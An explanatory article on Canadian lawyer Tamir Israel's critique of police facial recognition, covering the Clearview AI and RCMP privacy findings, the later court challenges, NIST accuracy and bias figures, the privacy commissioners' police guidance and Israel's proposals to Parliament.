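# Tamir Israel on Police Facial Recognition, Clearview AI and Privacy Regulators in Canada

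## How did Canadian police use Clearview AI, and what did privacy regulators find?

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. An investigator who has a photograph of someone but no name can run a one-to-many search, which compares that face with a whole database to find possible identities. In early 2020, Canadians learned that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, had been running such searches on a database of billions of photographs. Clearview AI, an American company, had copied the photographs from the public internet without asking the people in them.

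Tamir Israel is a Canadian lawyer who has written about police facial recognition and testified on it before Parliament, first at CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa's technology law clinic, and later at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA). He still appears to be there, since the CCLA's *UN Human Rights Watchdog Finds Proposed Surveillance Law (Bill C-22) Runs Afoul* (2026), a November article on a federal surveillance bill, lists "Tamir" as its author.

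### How a Clearview search works

*Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) gives the most detailed public description of the product. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) ran the investigation with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta.

Clearview collects images with a crawler, a program that moves through public web pages and copies any image in which it detects a face, along with the page title, a description and the source link. Clearview told the four commissioners that its crawler did not copy images behind privacy settings and obeyed robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers to keep out. Clearview kept everything the crawler copied on its servers indefinitely, even after the original had disappeared from the internet.

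A neural network then reduces each face to a template of 512 data points, which Clearview calls a vector. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the same network makes a template of the face in it, and the software compares this with every template in the database. The officer gets a candidate list with a thumbnail of each face that seems to match and a link to the page where the crawler found it. Clearview said that it held no names, addresses or dates of birth, but the link may open a social media profile that shows the person's name.

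A candidate list does not establish a person's identity, because the software can miss someone who is in the database or return somebody who merely looks similar. Under a written procedure, members of the RCMP's child exploitation unit were to treat all results as leads. A Clearview search could return a wider range of people than a search of police mugshots. By 2021 Clearview's database held more than three billion images, including images of children, and the vast majority of the people in them had never had anything to do with a crime.

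### How the police use came to light

Press reports about Clearview appeared in January 2020, and late that month Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament, complained to the OPC. He worried, among other things, that police might use the tool to identify protesters. On 29 January the OPC asked the RCMP whether it was using Clearview, and the RCMP said it was not.

This was false. The RCMP had bought two licences the previous October for its National Child Exploitation Crime Centre, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's special report to Parliament, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). Its members had also opened 17 free trial accounts, and the 19 accounts were spread across national headquarters and divisions in four provinces. The force corrected its answer only in February, after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's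 client list and that the RCMP was on it. It said that its privacy unit had consulted internal technical experts before answering the regulator, and that none of them knew about the accounts.

Other forces had also tried Clearview. According to the company, law enforcement agencies and organisations across Canada had 48 accounts and had run thousands of searches. Only the RCMP paid for the service, while various provincial agencies used free trials for several months, running tens or hundreds of searches per account and, in one case, thousands. The four commissioners did not name these agencies, and we cannot infer the number of forces involved from the number of accounts.

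The free trials bypassed the usual checks. RCMP members could try a new technique with local approval, and supervisors decided whether it needed a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of a programme's privacy risks and how to reduce them. Nobody did an assessment before using any of the 19 accounts.

Clearview told the commissioners that in March 2020 it suspended every Canadian user except the RCMP. The OPC asked the RCMP to stop using Clearview while it investigated. The RCMP declined, though on 5 March it told its divisions to use facial recognition only to identify victims of child sexual exploitation in urgent cases, or where someone faced imminent death or serious injury. The searches ended in July 2020, when Clearview pulled out of Canada.

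### The February 2021 findings on Clearview

The four commissioners published their joint findings in February 2021. PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for the private sector, and its provincial equivalents require an organisation to get consent before it collects personal information, unless an exception applies. The commissioners considered a face template especially sensitive, because it is a key to a person's identity and hard to change, so they held that Clearview needed express consent. Clearview agreed that it had never asked anybody for consent, but said it did not have to because the photographs were "publicly available".

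Most of the legal argument was about that phrase. It is a defined term under PIPEDA, and information qualifies only if it is public and of a kind listed in the regulations. The list includes "a publication, including a magazine, book or newspaper", where the individual has provided the information. Clearview argued that public blogs and social media are publications too, that the definition "could hardly be broader", and that the constitutional guarantee of free expression required a generous reading. It added that people can expect little privacy in pictures they have made public or allowed others to make public.

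The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners answered that courts treat privacy statutes as quasi-constitutional, so exceptions must be narrow. A social media page, unlike a printed magazine, changes constantly, and its owner can later restrict or delete what is on it. Under Clearview's reading, nearly everything on the open internet would count as a publication, and users would lose that control. The commissioners added that many of the photographs must have come from third parties, so the person pictured had not provided them. This argument is harder to rebut because it does not depend on what "publication" means, but it covers only part of the database. Quebec's statute has no "publicly available" exception, only one for information that is public by law. Clearview argued that a wider exception had to be implied, but the Quebec commissioner rejected that argument.

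Even with consent, Clearview would have broken these laws, because they also require a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioners found that Clearview's purpose, which they described as mass identification and surveillance by a private company for commercial gain, did not meet that requirement. The use was unrelated to people's reasons for posting the pictures, would often work against their interests, and exposed millions of uninvolved people to risks such as misidentification or a data breach.

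Clearview replied that its purpose was to help police solve serious crimes and that a search did no more harm than googling someone's name. It argued that police were responsible if they accused the wrong person, because Clearview only supplied possible matches, as a witness does at a line-up. The commissioners accepted that facial recognition can help investigate serious crime. But police collect information under public powers limited by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, while Clearview was a for-profit company with no such powers. The line-up comparison also fails to address much of the complaint, which began with the copying of the photographs, before any officer acted on a match.

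The commissioners made no finding on the software's accuracy. Clearview had submitted a test by a panel it commissioned, which reported 100% accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose method the panel claimed to have followed, called the test "misleading". Because the commissioners did not rely on either position, their findings on consent would stand even if the software never made a mistake.

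Late in the process, Clearview also argued that Canadian law did not apply to it because it operated entirely in the United States. The commissioners pointed out that it had marketed itself to Canadian police and publicly called Canada part of its core market. They recommended that it stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images of people in Canada, and delete those it had. Clearview offered to consider staying out of Canada for two more years if the commissioners suspended the investigation and issued no report, but they published their report anyway.

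### The June 2021 findings on the RCMP

The RCMP is subject to a different statute, the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions. Section 4 allows an institution to collect personal information only if it "relates directly to an operating program or activity". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) reasoned that an operating programme must be lawful. Because Clearview had gathered its images unlawfully, collecting them from Clearview could not be part of a legitimate RCMP programme, and each collection broke section 4. The OPC argued that a looser reading would let government bodies reward companies that break privacy law while pursuing their mandates.

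The RCMP rejected this, saying that section 4 does not expressly require an institution to verify a supplier's legal authority and that the force had no expertise in PIPEDA. It accepted that *apparent* unlawfulness might be a bar, but saw none here because it had relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were public.

The RCMP has a point about the Act's wording, and the OPC partly conceded it by urging Parliament to amend the Act to make the duty clear. The RCMP's claim of an unreasonable burden is less persuasive, because the force took no active steps to check and kept using Clearview for months after the press and the regulator had both raised the question. When he presented the findings, Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, said the two sides were in "fundamental disagreement" (Therrien (2021), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*).

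The RCMP's account of its searches also conflicted with Clearview's records. The RCMP had said publicly that it used Clearview mainly to identify and rescue child victims of online sexual abuse. In May 2020 it told the OPC that it had used the tool 78 times: 19 times to identify victims, 14 times to look for suspects who were evading police, and 45 times as tests on members' own faces, consenting people or inanimate objects. Clearview recorded 521 searches. Only 33 of these, about 6%, came from accounts with a victim identification label, and the OPC concluded that the RCMP had not accounted for about 85% of the total.

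The 85% figure measures missing records rather than proven misuse. The RCMP explained that a single "use" might cover several searches, for instance of the same child at different ages or in different light. The OPC accepted that all 521 searches could conceivably belong to the 78 uses, but the RCMP had no records to prove it. The OPC also suggested that the lack of records made professional purposes less likely. This has some merit, since the RCMP said it tracked searches only when they supported an investigation, but casual tests would also have gone unrecorded.

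The OPC also applied the common-law test for police powers to the searches. Police must first show that an action falls within one of their duties, and then that it is a justifiable use of their powers, given the importance of the duty, the need for the interference and how far the action intrudes on liberty and privacy. The RCMP could not meet the first requirement for most of the searches because it could not say what their purpose was. The OPC made no finding on whether the searches breached the Charter.

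In January 2020 the RCMP promised to complete a privacy impact assessment before it deployed any facial recognition. By June it had completed only the checklist that institutions use to decide whether they need one. The OPC gave it 12 months to train its decision-makers, track every new way of collecting personal information and assess whether each was legal before using it. The RCMP agreed to do all of this but still denied that it had broken the law. In March 2021 it had already set up the National Technology Onboarding Program, a unit to identify, assess and track new investigative techniques centrally. The OPC published draft guidance for police forces in the same document.

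### From recommendations to court orders

The OPC could not compel anyone to follow its recommendations. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa points out in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* that the federal commissioner, unlike the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, cannot issue binding orders. The OPC could get a binding result against Clearview only through the Federal Court. The regulators had explained this to Clearview in a letter, which the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia quotes in its order. Clearview answered that it had already left Canada and could not carry out the other two recommendations.

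All three provincial commissioners then issued orders, those of British Columbia and Alberta in December 2021. The British Columbia order bars Clearview from offering its service in the province. It also requires the company to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of people there without consent and to delete those already collected. Clearview had agreed, in litigation in Illinois, to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of them, but it said it could not do the same for British Columbia and did not say why. The order binds only Clearview, so it does not stop police in the province from buying facial recognition from another company.

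Clearview challenged all three orders in court. In British Columbia, it lost in December 2024 and again on 18 February 2026, when the Court of Appeal decided *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). The main issue was whether a provincial statute could apply to an American company that no longer had customers in the province. Justice Iyer, writing for all three judges, considered the periods before and after July 2020 separately. She held that Clearview had a sufficient connection to the province before then because it was doing business there, and that a company cannot avoid an order about past conduct by leaving.

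After July 2020 Clearview had no clients in British Columbia but kept collecting faces there. It argued that these images were incidental because its crawler collects images regardless of location. Justice Iyer reasoned that access to the province was essential to Clearview's business, which depends on gathering faces from everywhere and, by the company's own account, cannot exclude British Columbia. Clearview objected that a single photograph of one resident would then bring any company in the world under the province's law. She replied that the case concerned systematic collection, in a database that had grown from three billion images to 30 billion by 2023. It is still unclear whether the law would apply to a much smaller scraper.

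The court asked only whether the commissioner's conclusions on consent and purpose were reasonable, and held that they were. The law firm BLG's *Beyond BC* highlights the court's remark that the statute "balances a need with a right", meaning that companies have no right to personal data that could be weighed against the individual's right to protect it. The commissioner had not addressed Clearview's free-expression argument, but the court held that this did not make his decision unreasonable.

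The same argument partly succeeded in Alberta. In 2025, Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench ruled that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview and that the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" was reasonable. But he also found that the consent rule and the narrow exception together infringed freedom of expression, as Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta* explains. According to a summary by the law firm Blakes, *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement*, the exception now also covers what people themselves post online without privacy settings. The purpose must still be reasonable, and the judge left the order against Clearview in place. If his reasoning is upheld, the consent objection to scraping open profiles will be much weaker in Alberta, and the case against a company like Clearview will rest largely on its purpose.

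None of this litigation has clearly finished. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a running entry on the case, gives 9 October 2026 as the date for the Alberta appeal. In Quebec, Clearview won a partial sealing order in March 2025, but the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, published after the British Columbia appeal ruling, reports no decision there on the merits. In the British Columbia case, the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that Clearview applied for leave to appeal on 20 April 2026 and filed its final reply on 1 June, with no decision as of 4 June.

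## Why does Tamir Israel object to police facial recognition?

Israel made most of his factual case before the commissioners released their Clearview findings. *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Israel, 2020), a long report he wrote at CIPPIC, examines border control, but much of it explains how the technology works and fails in any setting. He discussed the subject on a university panel on 2 February 2021, shortly before the findings. On 16 June 2022 he applied the argument to police in testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2022).

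### Identification without the person's knowledge

Israel told the committee that facial recognition stands apart because it can be used in secret, and that others can compile the databases "without participation by individuals". An officer can take fingerprints only when the person is present, but a camera can capture a face from across the street, and an investigator can also search with an old photograph or a social media picture. Israel said Canadian police had already used facial recognition on arrested suspects' phones, on CCTV footage from around crime scenes and on surveillance photographs that officers took in public places.

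Israel worries that people will lose their anonymity, including those who are not suspects, because every search checks their faces too. Raveendran reports in *American tech company violated Canadian privacy rights with facial recognition tool* that he told the 2021 panel that adoption had been rapid and often hidden from the public, and that continued use could change what we mean by "privacy".

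Jacob Schroeder, a lawyer for the OPC on the same panel, said facial recognition can benefit society by helping to catch criminals, though he too feared constant surveillance. Police have a stronger case for using it to identify victims, and the RCMP counted 19 uses of Clearview for that purpose. A child in an abuse image may be unable to come forward and is unlikely to be in a mugshot database, but might appear in family photographs online. The most persuasive police use therefore depends on a database of people who never gave police their picture, which is what Israel objects to.

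A wrong lead also tends to do less damage when police are looking for someone to protect. Israel's testimony did not treat victim identification separately, and his argument is weaker for those searches. Still, we cannot tell from the 19 uses how many victims police found, or whether they could have found them another way, and the case for using facial recognition to rescue children does not apply to every search for a suspect.

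### Accurate enough to trust, but still prone to error

Israel described the technology as "accurate enough to inspire confidence in its users" but error-prone enough that serious mistakes will continue. This is partly because each search makes so many comparisons. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of six million faces has about a 6% chance of producing a false match. (Israel's report gives 60% for this example, which is ten times too high.) At the same rate, a search of three billion images, the size of Clearview's database in 2021, would produce about 30 false matches.

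Operators can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match, but the software will then miss more people who are in the database. Israel cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which a leading algorithm, set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, missed 0.16% of people in a database of 640,000 images and 4.51% in a database of 12 million.

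Poor photographs make this worse. Passport Canada reported that its system put the right person among the top ten candidates more than 90% of the time with the best images. With lower-quality images, such as photographs from the RCMP, the figure fell to 75%.

Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2020. In slides with data up to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother describes "broad durable gains" and warns of the risk of using old algorithms. According to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, the vendor Idemia came first in NIST's 2026 mugshot tests, including one with 12 million identities, and cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% in a year.

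These gains weaken Israel's claim about accuracy, at least for good photographs, but less so for grainy CCTV footage. They may also strengthen his point about trust, because a reviewer who rarely sees the software fail has less reason to doubt it when it does.

### The list of 25 candidates

Israel asked the committee to imagine officers who search Clearview or a mugshot database with a grainy CCTV image and get back 25 possible suspects. If the 25 are all different people, at most one is the person on camera, so at least 24 are wrong. If the person is not in the database, all 25 are wrong. The minimum is lower if the list contains several photographs of one person, which can easily happen with scraped images. In his 2020 report, Israel made the same point about a list of 50, which contains at least 49 false positives, but he did not do the calculation for the committee.

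The sum doesn't measure how often police choose the wrong person. The software ranks its candidates, and a good algorithm often puts the right one first. The other 24 may not be harmed if a careful reviewer discards them. US Justice Department officials went further, arguing that the FBI's system cannot produce false positives because it supplies leads rather than identifications. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, disagreed. The FBI had reported that the right person appeared in the top 50 results 86% of the time, and the auditors considered this figure incomplete without a false positive rate.

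Israel agrees with the auditors and adds that agencies should record how often investigators pick the wrong face from the software's list. That error rate would be the most useful figure in the dispute because it measures the software and the reviewer together.

He expects reviewers to do badly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Photo line-ups already lead police to fixate on the wrong suspect, and Canadian courts give line-ups little weight as evidence of identity. He argues that officers question facial recognition results even less, partly because they cannot see how the software reached them.

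A candidate list also lacks a safeguard that a proper line-up has. In a line-up, police place the suspect among people they know to be innocent, so if a witness picks one of those people, police know the witness is mistaken. Anyone on a candidate list could be the suspect, and the software chose them all because they resemble the image.

Much of Israel's evidence for automation bias comes from related fields. He cites interviews in which European officials described high trust in biometric databases, and a 2011 study suggesting that automated rankings can undermine fingerprint examiners' work. He also points to Canadian airport kiosks, where officers checked the machines' decisions but travellers from countries such as Iran and Jamaica still went to secondary inspection more often. This evidence makes his prediction plausible, but none of it comes from studies of police officers choosing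 from a list of faces, and the kiosk result may have other causes.

Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal MP, told Israel that other witnesses considered human involvement imperative. He agreed that it was "an integral part" but said it was "not enough". Training should help to some extent. Reviewers have less reason to defer to the software if they know that nearly everyone on the list is innocent and treat the results as leads, as the RCMP's child exploitation unit was supposed to do. But training cannot add detail that a grainy image lacks. Independent evidence, such as proof of where the suspect was at the time, is a better safeguard.

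Police have made arrests without such evidence. Raveendran recounts that officers in Detroit wrongfully arrested a man for shoplifting in 2020 and held him for 30 hours. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who testified alongside Israel, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that false matches had led police to arrest several Black men in the United States. Israel also cites criticism of American police forces for arresting people based only on a candidate list.

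Bhandari and Israel named no wrongful arrest in Canada, and we cannot calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many searches police ran. But the cases show that human review has failed to catch serious mistakes, which supports Israel's claim that human review is not enough on its own.

### Where the figures of 20, 50 and 120 come from

Israel told MPs that even the best algorithms can falsely match Black women 20 times as often as white men, Native American men 50 times as often, and Native American women 120 times as often. His figures come from a study that NIST published in December 2019. NIST tested both one-to-many searches and one-to-one algorithms, which check whether two photographs show the same person. Israel's figures are all from the one-to-one tests of a single algorithm, visionlabs_007. Most of the other algorithms did worse than this one, which he chose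 because it was one of the best performers and showed relatively small differences between groups.

For this kind of test, NIST gives the software pairs of photographs of different people and counts how often it wrongly declares a match. The photographs here were good-quality mugshots, and the threshold allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons of white men. At that setting, Israel reports these rates:

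| Group, as NIST labelled it | False match rate | Roughly one in | Compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 |
| Black women | 0.019% | 5,300 | 19 times |
| American Indian men | 0.05% | 2,000 | 50 times |
| American Indian women | 0.12% | 830 | 120 times |

Whether such gaps carry over to a police search depends on the software. Some one-to-many systems compare the searched face with each stored face separately, then sort the scores. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page with 2025 data, explains that the gaps will matter in those systems and will grow if the affected group is present both in the database and among the people searched for. Other systems work differently and need separate tests.

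If police ask for 25 candidates regardless of score, every search returns at least 24 wrong people, and the threshold behind Israel's figures has no effect. Racial bias would appear in other ways, such as higher scores for wrong candidates or a lower ranking for the right person. In 2019 NIST suggested that this might be happening to Black women. Its one-to-many tests also found that false positive rates for Black women were often about ten times those for white men, though a few algorithms showed little difference on good mugshots. So the figure of 120 is real, but it does not mean that a police search is 120 times as likely to implicate a Native American woman.

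Newer tests measure one-to-many searches directly. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches that compare high-quality application photographs with about 728,000 border-crossing images. In one example, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for East European women. In a third, the rate was no more than three times that for East European women.

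NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases, because a group with more faces in a database has more chances of a false match. The database used here held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which can explain only a small part of the 200-fold gap. It held far fewer West African women than East European women, so the 19-fold gap probably understates the difference per comparison.

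The results strengthen Israel's general point about racial bias but also support the reply that a better algorithm can remove much of that bias. Idemia says its 2026 submission reached the top tier for fairness in false positives. A lot therefore depends on which product a police force buys and whether it publishes the error rates. In 2020, IT World Canada quoted Israel complaining that the Canada Border Services Agency refused to release error rates for its kiosks.

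The newer one-to-many test groups people by birth in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe, so it cannot update the figures for Native Americans, a gap that matters in Canada.

### Unequal use of an accurate system

Israel would object to police facial recognition even if it made no errors. He told the committee that police would use it disproportionately against Indigenous, Black and other marginalised people, as they had used street checks. In a street check, also called carding, officers collect identifying information from people they do not suspect of an offence. Greater accuracy would not prevent this disproportionate use, and might make unequal policing more effective.

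Israel based this prediction on a different police practice and gave the committee no racial breakdown of Canadian searches. Officers may have less discretion in these searches than in street stops if most searches start with an image of a crime, such as footage of a robbery. But officers decide whom to photograph when they take the surveillance photographs on Israel's list. The database matters too. A mugshot collection reproduces past patterns of arrest, while a database like Clearview's spreads the burden more widely but includes far more people with no connection to crime.

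### How border photographs reach the police

Border agencies are well placed to build face databases. Travellers have little choice about providing a good photograph, officials verify the name attached to it, and the law allows more intrusion at a border than elsewhere. Israel argues that others will want to use these databases. At first, police may send occasional requests. For example, the border agency's privacy assessment for its airport kiosks provided for case-by-case information requests from law enforcement.

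In a Canadian precedent outside border control, British Columbia's public auto insurer added facial recognition to its driver's licence database to prevent licence fraud, then used the system to identify unknown people in photographs that police sent it.

Australia's governments went much further in 2017, when they agreed to connect passport, visa and driver's licence photographs through a central hub that would let police search them using a CCTV still. The bill to authorise this did not restrict searches to serious offences or require suspicion of a particular person. A parliamentary committee rejected the bill in 2019 and asked for a complete redraft, but a service that checked faces one-to-one against immigration images had been running since 2016.

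In response, the public safety minister's office told IT World Canada that airport kiosks only compare a traveller with the photograph in their own passport and do not search a database. Israel accepted that Canada's use of facial recognition had been less intrusive than other countries'. But he noted that in 2017 the border agency had also tested screening travellers against a watch list, and that practice could change quickly without a proper legal framework.

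This is why he prefers decentralised storage. If the reference photograph is stored on a passport chip, a thief who breaks the chip's security gets one face, and no agency can search millions of chips at once. A breach of a central database can expose everyone in it, and an agency can run new kinds of searches on it without those people knowing. Israel also recommends deleting the original image once the software has made a template, because templates from one vendor's system generally do not work in another's.

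Decentralised storage has limits. Attackers have read passport chips remotely, and copying a photograph to a chip does not remove it from Passport Canada's central collection, which the agency already searches for fraud. A more basic problem for police is that they cannot use a chip to identify a stranger on CCTV, because it only confirms a claimed identity. Storing photographs only on chips would protect travellers by preventing the one-to-many searches that investigators want.

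## Is regulators' guidance enough, or does Canada need a statute or a moratorium?

If police have a central database, someone has to decide when they may search it. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners first tried to do this in June 2021, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published their draft guidance for police together with its findings on the RCMP.

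### The draft guidance

The commissioners wrote the draft for federal, provincial, regional and municipal police. They excluded border agencies and private security firms, so the draft would not have covered the airport systems that Israel studied in 2020. It explained what existing law required and recommended good practice, but created no new legal duties. The commissioners also wrote that the draft should not be read as endorsing police facial recognition.

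Under the draft, police needed lawful authority for every step that involved personal information, from training the algorithm to building the database and collecting an image of the person they wanted to identify. A judge can give that authority in a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the technique will produce information about it. Police might also find authority in a statute or the common law, but the draft did not settle some important cases. The Identification of Criminals Act, for instance, lets police photograph people charged with or convicted of certain crimes, but the commissioners told police to get legal advice on whether it also covers facial recognition searches of those mugshots. Police also had to make sure that their suppliers had lawful authority for the photographs, a duty the RCMP said it did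 not have.

The commissioners also said that, to show a programme is necessary and proportionate, police should have evidence that it meets a specific need, that it is likely to work, that nothing less intrusive would do, and that the benefits justify the intrusion. A general appeal to public safety was not enough. They wrote that preventing a known terrorist plot would justify more intrusion than catching someone for minor vandalism, and that mass surveillance might never be proportionate.

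The commissioners wanted each algorithm independently tested for accuracy, including its error rates for different racial, gender and age groups. They said a trained officer must review every match before anyone acted on it. Police could choose their own similarity threshold but should stop using a system if tests showed "meaningful variation" in error rates between groups. The commissioners did not define "meaningful", and a strict reading would rule out many algorithms that NIST has tested.

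The draft also mistakenly described the similarity score as an estimate of the probability that a match is correct, and the final version kept the error. The score measures how alike two templates are. The probability that a candidate is the right person also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the person police are looking for is in the database. If not, the probability is zero, however high the score. An officer who reads a score of 95% as a 95% chance of a correct match will trust the software too much, which is the problem the commissioners wanted human review to solve.

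Under the draft guidance, police were to keep personal information no longer than necessary and promptly destroy images and templates of the general population unless they had a lawful reason to keep them. The draft set no maximum retention periods.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of consultation and call for comments* lists ten questions from the commissioners, with answers due by 15 October 2021. Six were about the draft guidance, including whether police could put it into practice and whether it might do harm. The other four were about the law: whether it was adequate, how to protect people in face databases, whether to limit police to purposes such as serious crime, and whether to ban some uses.

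### Would guidance legitimise the technology?

McPhail and Audibert (2021) wrote *Consultation response* for the CCLA, which Israel had not yet joined, and Privacy International, a London-based campaign group. They thought careful guidelines were better than none, but worried that people would discuss how police should use facial recognition and forget to ask whether they should. They wanted a moratorium until Canada had a law with independent oversight and effective enforcement. They also argued that no legal or technical safeguards could make mass surveillance acceptable.

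Their best evidence came from the CCLA's access to information requests, which indicated that many police forces were waiting for the guidelines before buying the technology. These forces may have wanted the guidance as permission, or waiting for it may have delayed purchases they would otherwise have made with less care. But as McPhail and Audibert note, Calgary's police adopted facial recognition in 2014 and Toronto's had used it since 2018, so withholding guidance would not have kept it out of Canada.

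In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021), the American group EPIC went further and asked for a complete ban. It argued that the draft guidance was more likely to "whitewash" abusive surveillance than to protect privacy, because police could say they were following it while setting their own standards. For example, the draft called for audits at "regular intervals", so a force that reviewed its data every ten years would technically comply. If there was no ban, EPIC wanted specific limits that outsiders could check.

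The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Notice of consultation and call for comments* (2021) is more favourable to the guidance. The Ottawa-based group (PIAC) thought the guidance would help police forces that wanted to improve, and that courts might use it as a standard. But other forces, it thought, could ignore it. PIAC wanted a statute specific to facial recognition and said a moratorium "may be wise" in the meantime. It also proposed requiring prosecutors to drop charges that resulted from a programme without proper documentation. This would give police a strong reason to comply, though it could also let guilty people go free because of a paperwork failure.

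PIAC and the CCLA drew different lessons from a British case. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watch list. PIAC took the ruling as proof that general privacy laws are too vague. McPhail and Audibert pointed out that British forces then cited it as showing that they could keep using the technology if they wrote better policies. Both are right about the case. Better policies are progress for someone who objects mainly to police discretion, but not for someone who objects to the technology itself.

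Kate Robertson and Cynthia Khoo, both research fellows, wrote Citizen Lab's *Consultation on Draft Guidance for Police Services' Privacy Obligations* (2021) in their individual capacities. They were more concerned about supervision than legitimacy. They wanted police to stop using facial recognition until suitable laws existed and the tools had proved reliable, necessary and proportionate. After that, they wanted police to need a judge's authorisation for investigative one-to-many searches and to undergo independent audits. They also pointed out that mugshot databases include photographs of people who were never charged or were acquitted, and that many forces delete these photographs only on request.

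By contrast, people directly responsible for policing generally worried at a meeting in September 2021 that the guidelines went further than existing law warranted, according to McPhail and Audibert. Respondents from law enforcement also told the commissioners that not every use carries the same risk, and warned that a duty to destroy data might lead to the loss of evidence that could clear someone.

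No submission from Israel or CIPPIC appears to be public. They may still have sent one, because the commissioners received 29 written submissions and said they would not post them online. Israel's work did reach the consultation through the Dais, a Canadian policy institute. *Now You See Me* (Stevens, 2021) credited him with the idea that police should use decentralised databases, which was the submission's only comment on the draft itself. The commissioners did not adopt the idea, though they continued to recommend storing facial recognition data separately from other personal information.

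### What changed in May 2022

The commissioners published the final version, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*, on 2 May 2022. It is stricter than the draft in several ways:

- Audits must take place every year, which answers EPIC's objection to "regular intervals".
- The officer who reviews a match should not be the investigator who asked for the search.
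- Police should remove a person's photograph from the face database after an acquittal or a pardon if they had included it because of the charge or conviction. The person should not have to ask.
- Police should publish their threshold, their test results, the number of searches each year, and the size and demographic makeup of the database.
- Contracts should require vendors to show that they comply with Canadian privacy law.

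The commissioners also told police to search only with "high-quality, timely images". A force that followed this strictly could not run the search in Israel's main example, which starts with a grainy CCTV picture. It also could not use facial recognition in many of the cases where investigators most want help.

However, the final text is weaker on constitutional privacy. The draft had presumed that facial recognition would generally engage a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though faces are visible in public. People need such an expectation before they can claim protection under section 8 of the Charter. The final version says only that the expectation depends on all the circumstances and that being visible in public does not automatically remove it. The commissioners also removed a concession in the same paragraph that people's expectations were "not yet clearly established", which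 PIAC had objected to.

The commissioners' guidance still sets no numerical limits on error. EPIC's *Canadian Privacy Commissioner Warns Against Police Use of Facial Recognition* criticizes this omission and objects that police, rather than communities, would decide whether to use the technology. The first complaint is only partly fair. A suitable threshold depends on the database and the purpose of the search, so a single national figure would make little sense, but the commissioners could have set a minimum threshold for each type of use.

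### The commissioners' legal framework

The commissioners did not think their own guidance was enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Recommended legal framework for police agencies' use of facial recognition* (2022), which they published the same day as the guidance, calls for a new law. They argued that Canada has statutes on police use of DNA, fingerprints and mugshots, but none specifically on facial recognition.

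Their framework would bar police from using facial recognition except for purposes that a statute expressly listed. In criminal investigations those purposes should be compelling, such as solving serious crimes. A statute might also allow searches for missing persons. Each use would have to be strictly necessary and proportionate as well.

Some uses would be illegal whatever the purpose. Police could not monitor peaceful protesters, carry out mass surveillance or build databases by collecting faces indiscriminately, including from the internet. They could search another organisation's database only under a narrow authorisation, and only if that organisation had collected its data lawfully. This rule would settle the RCMP's dispute with the OPC over suppliers.

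An independent body would review privacy impact assessments, inspect police programmes and issue binding orders. Before starting a programme, police would need the body's approval or would at least have to notify it. Only the approval requirement would let the body stop a bad programme before it begins.

### Israel's proposals to Parliament

Six weeks later, on 16 June 2022, Israel went further before the ethics committee, joining other groups in calling for a moratorium on facial recognition for public safety and national security, and on new uses at the border. He had called for a moratorium at the border in 2020, and the 2022 proposal extended this to the police and security services.

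If Parliament did not want a moratorium, Israel recommended changing the Criminal Code to limit police use of facial recognition to investigations of serious crimes. In the transcript, he adds "and in the absence of reasonable grounds to believe", which, read literally, would let police use it without such grounds. He presumably meant that police should need reasonable grounds, as they do for many warrants.

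He also favoured a permanent ban on automated, live biometric recognition by police in public spaces. The ban would cover faces and other biometrics, such as a person's walk or voice. He suggested that Parliament explore a broader rule to stop federal bodies from adopting new facial recognition capabilities without explicit approval in legislation or regulations.

His last proposals were to amend the two federal privacy laws, PIPEDA and the Privacy Act. Both would define biometric information as sensitive, and PIPEDA would always require express consent for it. Companies and government agencies would have to file impact assessments with the privacy commissioner before adopting intrusive technologies. The commissioner could examine such technologies in a public process and limit or suspend their use.

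| Issue | Commissioners, May 2022 | Israel, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Until there is a new law | Police follow the guidance | Moratorium |
| Ordinary investigations | Compelling purposes, such as serious crime | Serious crime only, if there is no moratorium |
| Live recognition in public | No mass surveillance; targeted use might be legal | Permanent ban |
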